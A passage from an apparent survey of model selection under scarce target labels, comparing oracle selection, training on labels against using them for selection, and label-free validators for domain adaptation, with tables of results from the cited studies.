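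An oracle score is an upper bound only for the candidates being compared, and a better model may exist outside them. Schmidt and colleagues averaged the weights of all the checkpoints in a run, a technique that needs no labels, and reached 62.8% on sentence inference. The oracle, which could only choose single checkpoints from the same run, reached 62.3%. In the two-frequency experiment, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues added examples from the test domain to the training data and reached 74.5% with ordinary training, nearly 11 points above the best score under oracle selection. The oracle score was a ceiling for the models they had trained on the other domains, but the network could learn to score higher.

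The oracle can also miss the best candidate, because it works from a limited number of labels. On Chinese relation extraction (identifying how people and things in a text are related), Chen and Ritter's label-free selector picked a model that scored 70.8, while the full oracle, using over 7,000 labelled sentences, picked one from the same 60 models that scored 69.1. With only 100 labelled sentences, oracle selection was sometimes worse than English selection. For names in German, oracle selection gave a score of 66.7 and English selection gave 69.9. A hundred labels were usually enough to tune test-time adaptation, but Chen and Ritter suggest that in tasks with many kinds of label, such as relation extraction, a sample of that size may not cover them all.

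Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that limiting the oracle's queries can also make its scores pessimistic, because it leaves fewer combinations to choose from. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects, ordinary training scored 67.1% when the 20-query oracle selected the model and 67.5% when selection used no target labels, though the difference is within the margin of error. An oracle score is therefore best read as an estimate of the best candidate's accuracy. It can be too low for these reasons, or too high if researchers use the same labels for choosing and scoring.

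The oracle in Schmidt and colleagues' experiments picks a separate checkpoint for each language, so its average across languages may combine scores from several models. A user who wants one model for all the languages might not be able to reach that average, even with labelled data in every language.

### The advantage of erratic training

Oracle selection favours methods whose checkpoints vary a lot in accuracy. Suppose two methods each produce 20 checkpoints with an average true accuracy of 70%, but the standard deviation is 1 point for the first method and 4 for the second. If the checkpoints are independent and normally distributed, the best one is expected to reach 71.9% for the first method and 77.5% for the second. A user who has to pick at random can expect 70% from either. Real checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the second method's advantage is usually smaller, but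 it remains.

Schmidt and colleagues show the effect on named-entity recognition in experiments with longer training. They trained for half the usual number of steps, the usual number and twice that number, and saved checkpoints in proportion.

| Training length | Oracle | English selection | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 50.4 | 48.8 | 48.8 |
| Usual | 51.0 | 47.4 | 47.1 |
| Double | 51.5 | 46.9 | 47.0 |

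Longer training raised the oracle score, but it would have given a worse model to a user without target labels who kept the last checkpoint or the one that did best in English. Publishing both scores, as Keung and colleagues propose, at least makes this visible, since the gap between the oracle and the last checkpoint grew from 1.6 to 4.5 points. The 20-query oracle considers only final checkpoints, which removes the advantage of choosing among checkpoints within a run. Methods whose results vary widely across hyperparameter settings still benefit from it, and oracle selection can change which method ranks first.

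### Scores that lose their label

An openly labelled oracle score does no harm to a reader who sees the label, but later papers may copy the number without it. Keung and colleagues noted in 2020 that the developers of XLM-R, a widely used multilingual model, had chosen checkpoints on the development sets of all the target languages jointly. They marked its results with an asterisk in their table of published zero-shot scores. In 2023, Schmidt and colleagues listed the XLM-R paper among those that do not sufficiently discuss how they selected models. They also cite three papers from 2021 that selected on target-language validation sets, and say that selection on English or target data often goes unreported. Readers can therefore lose track of how a score arose, though this evidence does not establish how often later papers quote oracle scores as zero-shot ones.

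Recent papers on multilingual models differ in how they select models and checkpoints. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) study transfer between two artificial languages for arithmetic. They train each model for a fixed 50,000 steps and keep those that reach at least 98% accuracy on held-out problems in both languages. They then test which other properties transfer between the languages without supervision in the target language. *LANGALIGN* (2025) stops training based on results on a held-out tenth of the training data. *TiME* (2025), which trains small models for single languages, chooses among 20 checkpoints using text in each language but no task labels.

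A system built for a 2025 competition on detecting subjective sentences is harder to classify. *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) reports choosing the approach and model for each language from development-set results and informal testing, and its entries included zero-shot tests in Polish, Ukrainian, Romanian and Greek. Choosing for these four languages was oracle selection if the developers had labelled development data in them, but not if they relied on data in other languages.

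*Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) is the closest of these papers to Keung and colleagues' proposal, although it studies pre-training on Arabic and English together instead of transfer from one to the other. It compares the peak accuracy reached during a run with the accuracy at the checkpoint that has the lowest loss on Arabic validation text, which can be selected without task labels. The median gap was at most 0.42 points in every setting and at every model size. The mean gap was 2.1 points for models trained on Arabic alone. In single-language training overall, the peak came after the selected checkpoint 84% of the time.

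## The view that labels used for choosing should be used for training

Perez and colleagues' rule of equal total labels compares a tuned method with a supervised model trained on the same labels. They are mainly concerned with what a method may be called, but other researchers use the comparison to judge whether the method is useful. If the supervised model is better, a user who has the labels should train on them instead of using them only to choose a model.

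In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), Oliver, Odena and colleagues make this argument about image classifiers that learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. Researchers usually simulate a shortage of labels by discarding most of the training labels from a fully labelled dataset, but they keep the whole validation set. On SVHN, a collection of digit images, this leaves 1,000 labelled images for training and 7,325 for choosing settings. On CIFAR-10, the numbers are 4,000 and 5,000. Oliver and colleagues point out that in a real application, the larger set would be used for training.

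They also doubt that extensive tuning would work with a validation set of realistic size. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring one model's error to within a percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 labelled examples, while the methods they compared often differed by about a point or less. They scored trained models on random subsets of the SVHN validation set. With subsets of 100 images, a tenth the size of the labelled training set, they could not reliably tell the methods apart, even when they compared the methods' scores on the same images.

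Researchers in semi-supervised learning knew about the problem. *Mean teachers are better role models* (2017), which introduced one of the methods in the comparison, concedes that a real user would not have a large labelled validation set, but defends using one because it allows a more thorough analysis. After the criticism, the developers of *DMT* (2020) used only 200 validation images for CIFAR-10. Each image then accounted for half a percentage point of accuracy, so they also scored models by the probability they assigned to the correct class. According to *Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning* (2023), oversized validation sets were still widespread five years after the criticism, and one was more than 50 times as large as the labelled training set.

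### Parsers trained on their tuning sentences

Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020) made the comparison in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, for parsers that divide sentences into nested phrases. Unsupervised parsers learn to do this from plain text, but the developers of several had chosen settings or when to stop training by the parsers' scores on 1,700 *Wall Street Journal* sentences with the correct phrases marked.

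Shi and colleagues retested four of these parsers. They tuned each one with a label-free criterion, such as how well it predicted text, and then with 15, 55 or 1,700 labelled sentences. For comparison, they trained an existing supervised parser on the same sentences. Tuning this parser also required a few labels, so they split the 15 sentences into 10 for training and 5 for development, the 55 into 50 and 5, and the 1,700 into 1,600 and 100. The table gives F1 scores on test sentences.

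| Parser | No labels | 15 labels | 55 labels | 1,700 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRPN, tuned on the labels | 42.4 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 44.9 |
| DIORA, tuned on the labels | 46.6 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| Compound PCFG, tuned on the labels | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| ON-LSTM, tuned on the labels | 39.0 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 52.0 |
| Supervised parser | – | 42.1 | 55.5 | 81.2 |
| Supervised, with augmentation | – | 52.5 | 58.5 | 82.6 |
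| Supervised, with augmentation and self-training | – | 53.4 | 61.2 | 85.1 |

With all 1,700 labeled sentences, the supervised parser scored 81.2 and the best unsupervised parser scored 52.0. With 15, the unsupervised ON-LSTM scored 51.5 and the supervised parser 42.1, so the labels were more useful for tuning. Without augmentation, training on the labels starts to beat using them only for model selection at between 15 and 55 sentences.

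Augmentation lowers the crossover point. Shi and colleagues replaced phrases in the labelled sentences with phrases from other labelled sentences, whether or not the result was grammatical, until they had 10,000 training examples. With only the original 15 sentences labelled, the supervised parser then scored 52.5, one point more than ON-LSTM. Five rounds of self-training, in which a new parser learns from the phrases that the previous parser marked in unlabelled sentences, raised the score to 53.4. The crossover point with augmentation is therefore at or below 15 sentences, and it depends on how much effort goes into the supervised parser as well as on the task.

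Self-training also improves unsupervised parsers, so a fair comparison should allow it for both supervised and unsupervised parsers. On another part of the corpus, five rounds of self-training raised ON-LSTM's score from 50.2 to 52.1 with 15 labels, and raised the score of the supervised parser with augmentation from 53.3 to 56.6, which increased the supervised parser's lead from 3.1 to 4.5 points.

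Tuning ON-LSTM with 15 labels raised its score by 12.5 points over label-free tuning, and the other 1,685 labels added only half a point. The same labels did not improve the Compound PCFG. Its original developers had kept the 10,000 most frequent words, replaced the rest with a single symbol, and reported a much higher score. Shi and colleagues kept all 35,000 words in this experiment. The smaller vocabulary was the setting that mattered, and no number of labels could have selected it because it was not among the candidates.

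F1 scores can penalize an unsupervised parser for finding sensible phrases because, as Shi and colleagues note, those phrases may conflict with the annotators' conventions. A supervised parser can learn those conventions from examples, so some of its 29-point lead may come from following them. Unsupervised parsers might compare better if they were tested inside a translation system, for example. But if a paper bases its claim of success on F1 scores, the supervised parser is still the relevant comparison. Shi and colleagues recommend that developers either tune without any labels or use as few as possible and report the results of a supervised parser trained on those labels.

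### Weak supervision without clean validation labels

Weak supervision replaces hand labelling with cheap, error-prone sources, often simple rules. In an example from *Losses over Labels* (Sam and Kolter, 2022), a rule marks a restaurant review as positive if it contains the word "delicious". The aim is to train a model that is more accurate than the rules. Developers usually choose the model's settings and stopping point using "clean" labels, which are correct labels supplied by people. Sam and Kolter observed that WRENCH, a standard benchmark, sets aside a tenth of its data for this purpose, which is often enough to train a supervised model. They added such a model to their comparison, with 10 to 100 labels per class. Their weakly supervised method beat it on one dataset, a collection of YouTube comments.

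Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Weaker Than You Think*, examined the problem on eight English datasets from WRENCH. Four involve classifying texts by topic, sentiment or type of question, two involve identifying relations between things in a text, and two involve recognising names. They tested five methods, from plain training on the weak labels to COSINE, one of the strongest, which repeatedly retrains a model on its own predictions. They selected models under three conditions:

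- with clean validation labels;
- with validation labels produced by the same rules as the training labels;
- with no validation data, using five randomly chosen sets of hyperparameters.

If W is the score of the weak labels themselves and P is the score of the trained model, the relative gain is (P − W)/W. Zhu and colleagues count a method as useful only if this is above zero, because otherwise a user could simply apply the rules. With clean validation labels, all five methods had gains. With rule-made validation labels, the gains nearly vanished, and the selected models were no better than those with random settings. (Two of the methods cannot run without validation data, so the third condition covers only the other three.)

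A probable reason is that a model can score better on rule-made validation labels by copying the rules' mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that a model pre-trained on plenty of text first learns patterns that agree better with the clean labels than with the weak ones, and later drifts towards the weak ones. Clean validation labels can therefore show when to stop training. Noisy ones can still be useful, however. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022) used them for early stopping in all its experiments, and its models worked well on clean data. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because a model can work well without beating the rules.

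Zhu and colleagues then varied the number of clean labels. When the labels were used only for selection, the benefit usually levelled off at about 30 per class, or 200 sentences for recognising names. To find how many labels it takes before training on them works better than selecting with them, they trained a language model directly on the same labels. They used fixed settings and 6,000 training steps, so it needed no extra labels for tuning.

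With fewer than five labels per class, COSINE did better than direct training. With ten, direct training was ahead on three of the four text-classification datasets. On the fourth, AGNews, COSINE still led one form of direct training by about a point at 20 labels per class, although another form had overtaken it. On relation datasets, direct training typically needed 10 to 20 labels per class to overtake COSINE. On the name datasets, it did so by 50 sentences on CoNLL-03, which has four kinds of name, and at 400 on OntoNotes, which has 18. Even 400 sentences are 0.3% of the number COSINE used with weak labels.

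These crossover points depend on a strong pre-trained model. Zhu and colleagues worked only in English and expect that direct training may need more labels in languages without such a model.

### The reply from harder datasets

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reproduced these results but attributed them to easy datasets. WRENCH's text-classification tasks mostly have few classes and need little specialist knowledge, and some of its rules are poor. Zhang and colleagues built BoxWRENCH, a benchmark of more demanding tasks. These include sorting bank customers' questions into 77 intents (Banking77), sorting product reviews into 31 categories (Amazon31), and identifying eight kinds of unfair clause in terms of service (Claude9).

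The crossover point was below 200 labels on four of six older datasets and above 1,000 on Banking77 and Amazon31. Supervised training never caught up on Claude9, which had 200 labels available.

Zhang and colleagues define the crossover point differently. Their supervised model has to beat the better of two weakly supervised models. One uses the clean labels only to decide when to stop training on the weak labels. The other continues training that model on the clean labels. The difference matters in their reproduction of the earlier experiments, for which the table gives scores in percent on five datasets.

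| Dataset | Clean labels per class | Clean labels only, for training | Weak labels, with clean ones for choosing | Weak labels, then training on clean ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 5 | 76.9 | 86.3 | 82.0 |
| AGNews | 50 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 5 | 76.7 | 84.3 | 91.5 |
| Yelp | 50 | 94.7 | 86.8 | 94.3 |
| IMDb | 5 | 63.0 | 81.9 | 79.4 |
| IMDb | 50 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| TREC | 5 | 60.3 | 66.2 | 81.5 |
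| TREC | 50 | 91.1 | 67.8 | 91.0 |
| ChemProt | 5 | 42.0 | 51.8 | 57.3 |
| ChemProt | 50 | 70.7 | 58.3 | 73.7 |

On every dataset in the table, five labels per class were more useful for choosing a model than for training one, while 50 per class were more useful for training. On ChemProt, a set of sentences about chemicals and proteins, training on 50 labels per class scored 12 points higher than using them to choose a model. The model trained on weak labels and then on clean ones did better still.

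The high crossover points on the new datasets are therefore evidence that weak labels add something useful to clean ones, not that clean labels should be saved for choosing. When Zhang and colleagues ran COSINE with clean labels used only for validation, it did slightly worse than supervised training on Banking77 and Amazon31 and slightly better on Claude9.

Zhu and colleagues had also tested continued training. It helped the simplest weakly supervised method most, and that method then matched or beat the more elaborate ones. With 50 clean labels per class, or 500 cleanly labelled sentences for name recognition, starting from weak labels improved on training with clean labels alone by less than 1% on six of the eight datasets.

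The two papers also count labels differently, Zhu and colleagues mostly per class and Zhang and colleagues in total. A thousand labels is about 13 for each of Banking77's 77 intents, close to the earlier figure of ten. For Amazon31 it is about 32 per class, but the advantage there is small. With about 1,450 clean labels, the weakly supervised model scored 74.3% after continued training and the supervised one scored 73.6%.

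Writing the rules took labels as well. The rule writers studied 250 labelled examples each for Banking77 and Amazon31, and 24 for Claude9, and the crossover points leave these out. On Banking77, weak labels plus 250 clean ones gave an accuracy of 75.2%, exactly what supervised training reached with 500. If the rule writers' 250 examples count, both models used 500 labels and neither had an advantage. On Claude9, the advantage survives this correction. The weakly supervised model scored 48.3 with 100 clean labels, and the supervised model scored 34.7 with 200. (These are macro-averaged F1 scores, which give every class equal weight.)

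### Why a dozen labels can be worth more for choosing

Labels used for choosing only have to pick out one of several finished models, such as the checkpoints in the photo-and-drawing example, whereas a supervised model has to learn the categories themselves from the labels, aided by any pre-training.

Suppose two trained classifiers have true accuracies of 80% and 40% and make independent errors. If we choose between them by their scores on 12 labelled examples and break ties with a coin toss, the better one is chosen about 98% of the time. If the accuracies are 80% and 78%, it is chosen only about 55% of the time, but a wrong choice lowers accuracy by just two points. A dozen labels can therefore prevent a very bad choice, which matters a lot when candidates differ as widely as ON-LSTM's apparently did. They can't rank methods that differ by a point, which was Oliver and colleagues' concern.

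Using labels to choose among candidates soon reaches a limit, because no choice can be better than the best candidate. So training on the labels usually overtakes choosing with them as their number grows. On TREC, going from 5 to 50 labels per class raised the score by 1.6 points when the labels were used for choosing and by 30.8 points when they were used for training.

Choosing carefully which examples to label further reduces the number of labels needed for selection. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called CODA, which combines the predictions of all the candidate models into a provisional label for each example and uses these labels to estimate how often each model mistakes one class for another. A person then labels the example expected to reveal most about which model is best, CODA updates its estimates, and the process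 repeats. Across 26 tasks, CODA found a model within one percentage point of the best using fewer than 25 labels more than half the time, and fewer than 100 labels more than 80% of the time.

### What moves the crossover point

The number of classes matters because a supervised model needs examples of each. Banking77 has more intents than about 60 labels can cover. With about 60 clean labels, supervised training alone reached 23.6%, while training on weak labels and then on the clean ones reached 56.5%. The rules that produced the weak labels supplied information about intents that had no clean example.

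Class imbalance has a similar effect. More than 90% of the sentences in Claude9 belong to one class, so a random sample of 50 contains on average fewer than five unfair clauses, spread across eight kinds. Supervised training on 50 labels had a macro-averaged F1 of 16.5, while combining weak and clean labels gave 34.5. A law graduate student had written the rules, which gave the model specialist knowledge that few of the labelled sentences could provide.

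Better weak labels also raise the crossover point. Zhang and colleagues revised the ChemProt rules with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience. They stopped the keyword "not" from matching words such as "notable", and made some rules consider the distance between the chemical and the protein in the sentence. The revised rules were right 63% of the time when they gave an answer, up from 55%, although they covered slightly fewer examples. Measured by F1, the crossover point doubled from about 800 labels to about 1,600. The improvement in accuracy was smaller.

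Rules can also serve more than one task. Zhang and colleagues translated Chinese and Japanese requests to a voice assistant into English and applied existing English rules instead of writing new ones. The crossover points were above 1,000 labels in both languages. In such cases, several tasks share the labels used to write the original rules, so counting those labels against a single task makes weak supervision look less attractive than it is.

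### Dividing a small set of labels

A developer who trains on every label has none left for tuning the supervised model. Shi and colleagues held back five sentences, and Zhu and colleagues used fixed settings. Kann, Cho and Bowman (2019), in *Towards Realistic Practices In Low-Resource Natural Language Processing*, tested a third solution, taking the stopping point for training from other languages. They argue that when a language has few labelled examples, at least part of a development set would be more useful for training.

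One of their experiments tested producing inflected forms of words in 103 languages, each with 100 training examples and 100 development examples. They compared stopping training at the best epoch on the target language's development set with stopping at the average best epoch for ten other languages. Using the target labels gave better results in 72 languages and worse results in 23. Average accuracy was 51.3% with them and 50.0% without, but the gap was much larger in Azeri, at 64% and 46%. In a second task, converting names between scripts, average accuracy was half a point higher without the target labels. Kann and colleagues did not add the freed development labels to the training set, so these figures show the effect of losing the labels for selection without the benefit of training on them.

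Keeping a small share of the labels for selection can avoid much of that loss. *Transfer Learning and Distant Supervision for Multilingual Transformer Models* (2020), a study of African languages, shrank the development set in proportion to the training set. With ten labelled sentences for training and ten for early stopping, the smaller development set had only a small effect on performance.

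## The view that models can be chosen without target labels

A developer with no target labels still has to choose a model. Some researchers treat this as a technical problem that would be solved by a good enough validator, a label-free stand-in for target accuracy. The developer could then tune a method thoroughly and still claim to have used no target labels. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, agree that any available target labels should go into training, and conclude that truly unsupervised adaptation has to rely on a validator. Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Tune it the Right Way*, found the existing validators ineffective and proposed a new one.

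### Why every validator needs an assumption

A validator can use the labelled source data, the unlabelled target inputs and the model itself. These don't always determine which model is better. Suppose two target tasks have the same source data and the same pictures, divided into two classes, but the class labels are swapped in the second task. A model with accuracy a on the first task has accuracy 1 − a on the second, yet any validator gives it the same score on both because the validator's inputs are the same.

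If two models have accuracies of 90% and 20% on the first task, they have accuracies of 10% and 80% on the second. The validator ranks them in the same order on both tasks, so it picks the worse model on one of the tasks. Every model's accuracy averages 50% over the two tasks, so no validator can achieve a higher average.

Complete swaps are rare in practice, but Saito and colleagues describe a milder case with artificial data. Their validator picks the better model if the target points belong to the green class, but the worse one if they belong to the red class. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases. A validator can therefore work only on targets that meet some assumption, and each validator below relies on a different one.

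### Scores from labelled source data

The simplest validator is source accuracy, the share of held-out source examples that a model classifies correctly:

(1/N) Σ 1[ argmax pᵢ = yᵢ ].

Here pᵢ is the model's list of class probabilities for example i, yᵢ is the true label, and the bracket is 1 if the most probable class is the true one and 0 otherwise. Selecting models this way assumes that those which do better on the source also do better on the target. Saito and colleagues point out that a model can score well by fitting the source without adapting at all.

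Importance-weighted cross-validation, which Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller presented in 2007, corrects for inputs that are more common in one domain than in the other. It assumes that a given input has the same label in both domains, and that the source contains every kind of input found in the target. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of input x in the source and the target, and let ℓ(x) be the model's error on x. The target error is then

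Σ q(x) ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · ℓ(x).

The right-hand side averages the errors over the source, weighting each by w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Labelled source examples are therefore enough to estimate the target error.

Suppose a model misclassifies 10% of outdoor images and 30% of indoor ones. The source is 80% outdoor and 20% indoor, while the target is half and half. The source error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. Each weight is the target share divided by the source share, which gives 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for outdoor images and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for indoor ones. The weighted error is then 0.8 × 0.625 × 10% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 30% = 20%, which is the correct target error. A second model with an error of 16% on both kinds of image has a higher source error than the first but a lower target error. Selecting by weighted error instead of source error therefore picks the second model, which is the better one on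 the target.

In practice, the true weights are unknown, so developers estimate them by training a domain classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input probability d of coming from the target, the input's weight is d/(1 − d). An outdoor image in the example should get d = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 0.385, and a weight of 0.625. The method fails for the photos and drawings because a domain classifier can distinguish every photo from a drawing. All the photos then get weights close to zero, and no reweighting of photos can show how a model handles line drawings.

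Deep embedded validation (DEV) adds a correction for unrepresentative samples. Let L be the weighted loss of each held-out source example and W its weight. The true average weight is always 1, so a sample with a higher average contains too many examples that resemble the target. DEV adjusts for this with

DEV = mean(L) − c · (mean(W) − 1), where c = Cov(L, W)/Var(W).

Musgrave and colleagues print the correction with a plus sign, but it has to be subtracted to reduce the variance. Suppose 1,000 held-out images happen to include 250 indoor ones instead of 200. The average weight is then 1.094 and the weighted error is 23.4%, which is too high. With c = 0.367, subtracting the correction brings the error back to 20%. But if the weights hardly vary, Var(W) is close to zero and the score can become extremely large. In 2022, Musgrave and colleagues rescaled the weights to prevent this, and the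 new version ranked models better than DEV on two of their datasets.

Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani (2025), in *Transductive Model Selection Under Prior Probability Shift*, assume instead that the classes change in frequency but not in appearance. Their example is an epidemic, in which more people have a disease but its symptoms stay the same. Importance weighting would go wrong here because someone with the same symptoms is now more likely to have the disease.

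Suppose classifier A recognises 90% of sick people and 70% of healthy ones, while classifier B recognises 60% and 90%. When 10% of people are sick, A is right 72% of the time and B 87%. If an epidemic raises the share of sick people to half, A is right 80% of the time and B 75%, so cross-validation on data from before the epidemic would pick the wrong classifier. Volpi and colleagues use labelled training data and the unlabelled new cases to estimate how many cases of each class every candidate gets right, then pick the candidate with the highest estimated accuracy. Their method averaged 77.1% accuracy across a collection of standard datasets, compared with 74.5% for ordinary validation and 74.3% for a neural network with default settings. They created the shifts themselves by resampling the test data, which guaranteed their assumption that only the class proportions change.

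Reverse validation also ends with a score on source labels. A developer adapts a model from photos to drawings and uses it to label the drawings. The developer then adapts a second model from drawings to photos, treating the guessed labels as true and the photos as unlabelled, and measures its accuracy on the photos. This assumes that wrong labels on the drawings lead to errors on the photos, but the errors could cancel out. If the first model matches photos of cats with drawings of dogs and the second matches them back again, the photos end up with the right labels although the drawings had the wrong ones. Reverse validation also doubles the training time, and it usually scores whole runs, so the developer needs another validator to choose a checkpoint.

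### Scores from predictions and features on the target

Other validators need no source data. One of them uses entropy, a measure of how unsure a prediction is:

H(p) = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ.

The entropy H of a prediction is zero if the model gives one class all the probability, and highest if it spreads the probability evenly. The validator averages H over the target inputs and picks the model with the lowest average. This assumes that confident models are usually right. However, a model that puts every drawing in the same class with full confidence also gets an average of zero, the best possible score.

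Information maximization guards against this by also rewarding variety:

IM = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction).

With two classes, a model scores 0 if it confidently puts every picture in one class or if it is undecided about every picture. A model that confidently puts half the pictures in each class gets the maximum score, ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Using this score therefore adds the assumption that the classes are about equally common. If 95% of the pictures show cats, a perfect classifier scores only 0.20, while a model that confidently splits the pictures in half scores 0.69 with an accuracy of at most 55%.

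Saito and colleagues' validator, soft neighborhood density (SND), assumes that target inputs with similar predictions belong to the same class. It works in three steps:

1. Treat the model's class probabilities for each target input as a vector, scale it to length 1, and compute the similarity Sᵢⱼ between every two inputs as the product of their vectors.
2. Turn each input's similarities to all the others into probabilities, Pᵢⱼ = exp(Sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(Sᵢₖ/τ). The small constant τ = 0.05 makes distant inputs count for almost nothing.
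3. Compute the entropy of each input's probabilities, average over all inputs, and pick the model with the highest result.

High entropy is good here because it means an input has many equally close neighbours. If a model sorts 1,000 drawings into ten tight clusters of 100, each drawing has 99 close neighbours and the score is ln 99 ≈ 4.6. But if the model gives all 1,000 drawings the same prediction, the score rises to ln 999 ≈ 6.9. Saito and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and advise developers to check that the model still fits the source data.

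The transfer score in *Can We Evaluate Domain Adaptation Models Without Target-Domain Labels?* combines three quantities for a model with K classes:

T = −U + H + |M|/ln K.

U measures how unevenly the final layer divides the feature space. Each of the K classes has a vector in that layer, and if the vectors are spread evenly, the angle between any two is arccos(−1/(K − 1)), or about 96° for ten classes. U is the average squared deviation from that angle. H is the Hopkins statistic, which is near 0.5 for randomly scattered features and near 1 for tightly clustered ones. M is the information-maximization score. The sum is a good guide for choosing a model only if an even division suits the target and the clusters match the true classes.

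The developer tracks the score over a window of three epochs and, when its standard deviation falls below 1% of its mean, selects the checkpoint from the best-scoring epoch in the window. The selected checkpoint outperformed the last one in 19 of 21 combinations of method and task, by up to 17.4 points. The window and threshold came from "simple validation" on Office-31, one of the experiments' datasets, so they may depend on target labels.

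The paper's comparison with other validators is weak evidence. Its figures for DEV, entropy and SND are identical to those Saito and colleagues had already published, while its own six results are all higher than those of the best candidate in their experiments. For the MCC method on VisDA-17, for example, the model chosen by the transfer score reached 79.5%, and Saito and colleagues' best candidate reached 74.5%. At least part of the difference must therefore come from how the models were trained.

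### How much accuracy label-free selection loses

In their own tests, Saito and colleagues found SND close to the oracle. On tasks where source and target share the same classes, the models selected by SND averaged 74.3% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for entropy and 75.5% for the best candidates. On one task where the target had only some of the source's classes, selecting by entropy gave a DANN model with 35.1% accuracy, while selecting by SND gave one with 70.8%.

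Musgrave and colleagues' 2021 experiments gave a very different result. They used each validator to choose the algorithm, settings and checkpoint together on 11 tasks. On every task, the model with the best SND score did no better than guessing, for example 3.2% accuracy with 31 classes. Across all the candidates, higher SND scores seemed to go with lower accuracy. Musgrave and colleagues then discarded models with less than 98% of the unadapted model's source accuracy, a stricter form of the check that Saito and colleagues advise, but the models chosen by SND were still at chance level. The results probably disagree because the candidates were different. Saito and colleagues tried four or five values of one setting for each method, usually near the default, while a wide random search is more likely to produce models that give every target input the same label.

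After the same filtering, information maximization lost an average of about 14 points to the oracle, and DEV lost about 15. On most tasks, these losses were larger than the gap between the best algorithm and DANN. They might be even larger in practice, because Musgrave and colleagues set the 98% threshold using the models that were most accurate on the target. Some losses were much smaller when the algorithm was fixed in advance. Information maximization then lost between 1.2 and 10.5 points, depending on the algorithm.

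The 2022 ranking by Musgrave and colleagues covered a million checkpoints from ten algorithms and 31 tasks. It gave extra weight to the top of each validator's list, because a validator that puts a useless model first will select that model, even if it orders nearly all the others correctly. The best validator was plain source accuracy for six algorithms and ClassAMI for three others, including MCC. ClassAMI groups the features into clusters and measures how well the clusters agree with the model's predicted labels. SND again did worst.

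With the best validator for each algorithm, the average loss against the oracle ranged from 1.7 to 6.3 points. A user might lose more, because Musgrave and colleagues needed target labels to identify the best validator for each algorithm. The averages also exclude a handwritten-digit task that the researchers considered an outlier. On that task, the validator recommended for the BSP algorithm selected models with an average accuracy of 18.2%, compared with 57.6% without adaptation.

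In *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023), Ericsson, Li and Hospedales extended this work to 15 validators and to adaptation without source data. They used separate sets of target images for adapting, validating and testing. The table gives average test accuracy in percent for some of the validators. V-measure, like ClassAMI, scores the agreement between clusters and predicted labels, and RankMe estimates how many independent dimensions the features occupy.

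| What the model adapts to | No adaptation | V-measure | RankMe | Information maximization | SND | Entropy | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and target data | 63.5 | 66.3 | 60.9 | 64.5 | 34.5 | 62.1 | 69.9 |
| Target data only | 56.5 | 61.3 | 59.4 | 57.2 | 56.8 | 35.0 | 64.9 |
| Small batches during use, artificially corrupted images | 70.6 | 60.9 | 81.2 | 65.5 | 66.7 | 61.2 | 85.5 |
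| Small batches during use, Office-Home | 57.0 | 32.5 | 31.5 | 28.3 | 37.4 | 5.0 | 58.7 |

In the first setting, the correlation between a validator's scores and test accuracy ranged from −0.60 to 0.65. V-measure had the highest correlation. When used with MCC, it recovered about 70% of the oracle's improvement over no adaptation. This result and ClassAMI's success in 2022 are fair evidence that comparing clusters with predictions works when labelled source data are available during adaptation. Without those data, V-measure's correlation with accuracy fell to 0.09, although the models it chose were still better than the unadapted model.

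The problem is more serious in the last row. With both adaptation methods, all 12 validators that Ericsson and colleagues could use in this setting chose models that did worse on average than the unadapted model, even though it was among the candidates. On the corrupted images, RankMe's choices beat no adaptation by more than ten points, so a developer who had tested it only there would have had good reason to trust it. Choosing the right validator for a new target is itself model selection, and a user without target labels cannot check the choice. Musgrave and colleagues argued in 2021 that a user of an inconsistent validator could waste time and money better spent on labelling target data.

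### A hundred labels compared with label-free scores

For models that adapt during use, *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* compared label-free scores with its sample of 100 target labels, which nearly matched the oracle. The comparison covers 30 combinations of method and dataset, and ties count for both sides. One score, consistency, measures how little a model's predictions change when its input images are blurred or recoloured.

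| Label-free way of choosing | 100 target labels did at least as well | Label-free choice did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 26 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Consistency | 22 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
| SND | 21 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Source accuracy | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Accuracy on another labelled dataset | 14 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

Choosing settings with the small labelled sample worked better than using any score computed from source or unlabelled target data, but slightly worse than choosing them on a different labelled dataset. Settings chosen on a different dataset can still do badly, however. When the stream of test images was ten times as long, they gave a method called TENT 28.7% accuracy on the CIFAR100-C dataset, compared with 60.4% for the oracle's settings.

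The study also compared the candidate each score selected with the median candidate, which represents an average choice of settings. Entropy, consistency and SND selected candidates worse than the median more often than better ones, while source accuracy did each equally often. For these methods, tuning with a score based only on unlabelled target data was often no better than not tuning at all.

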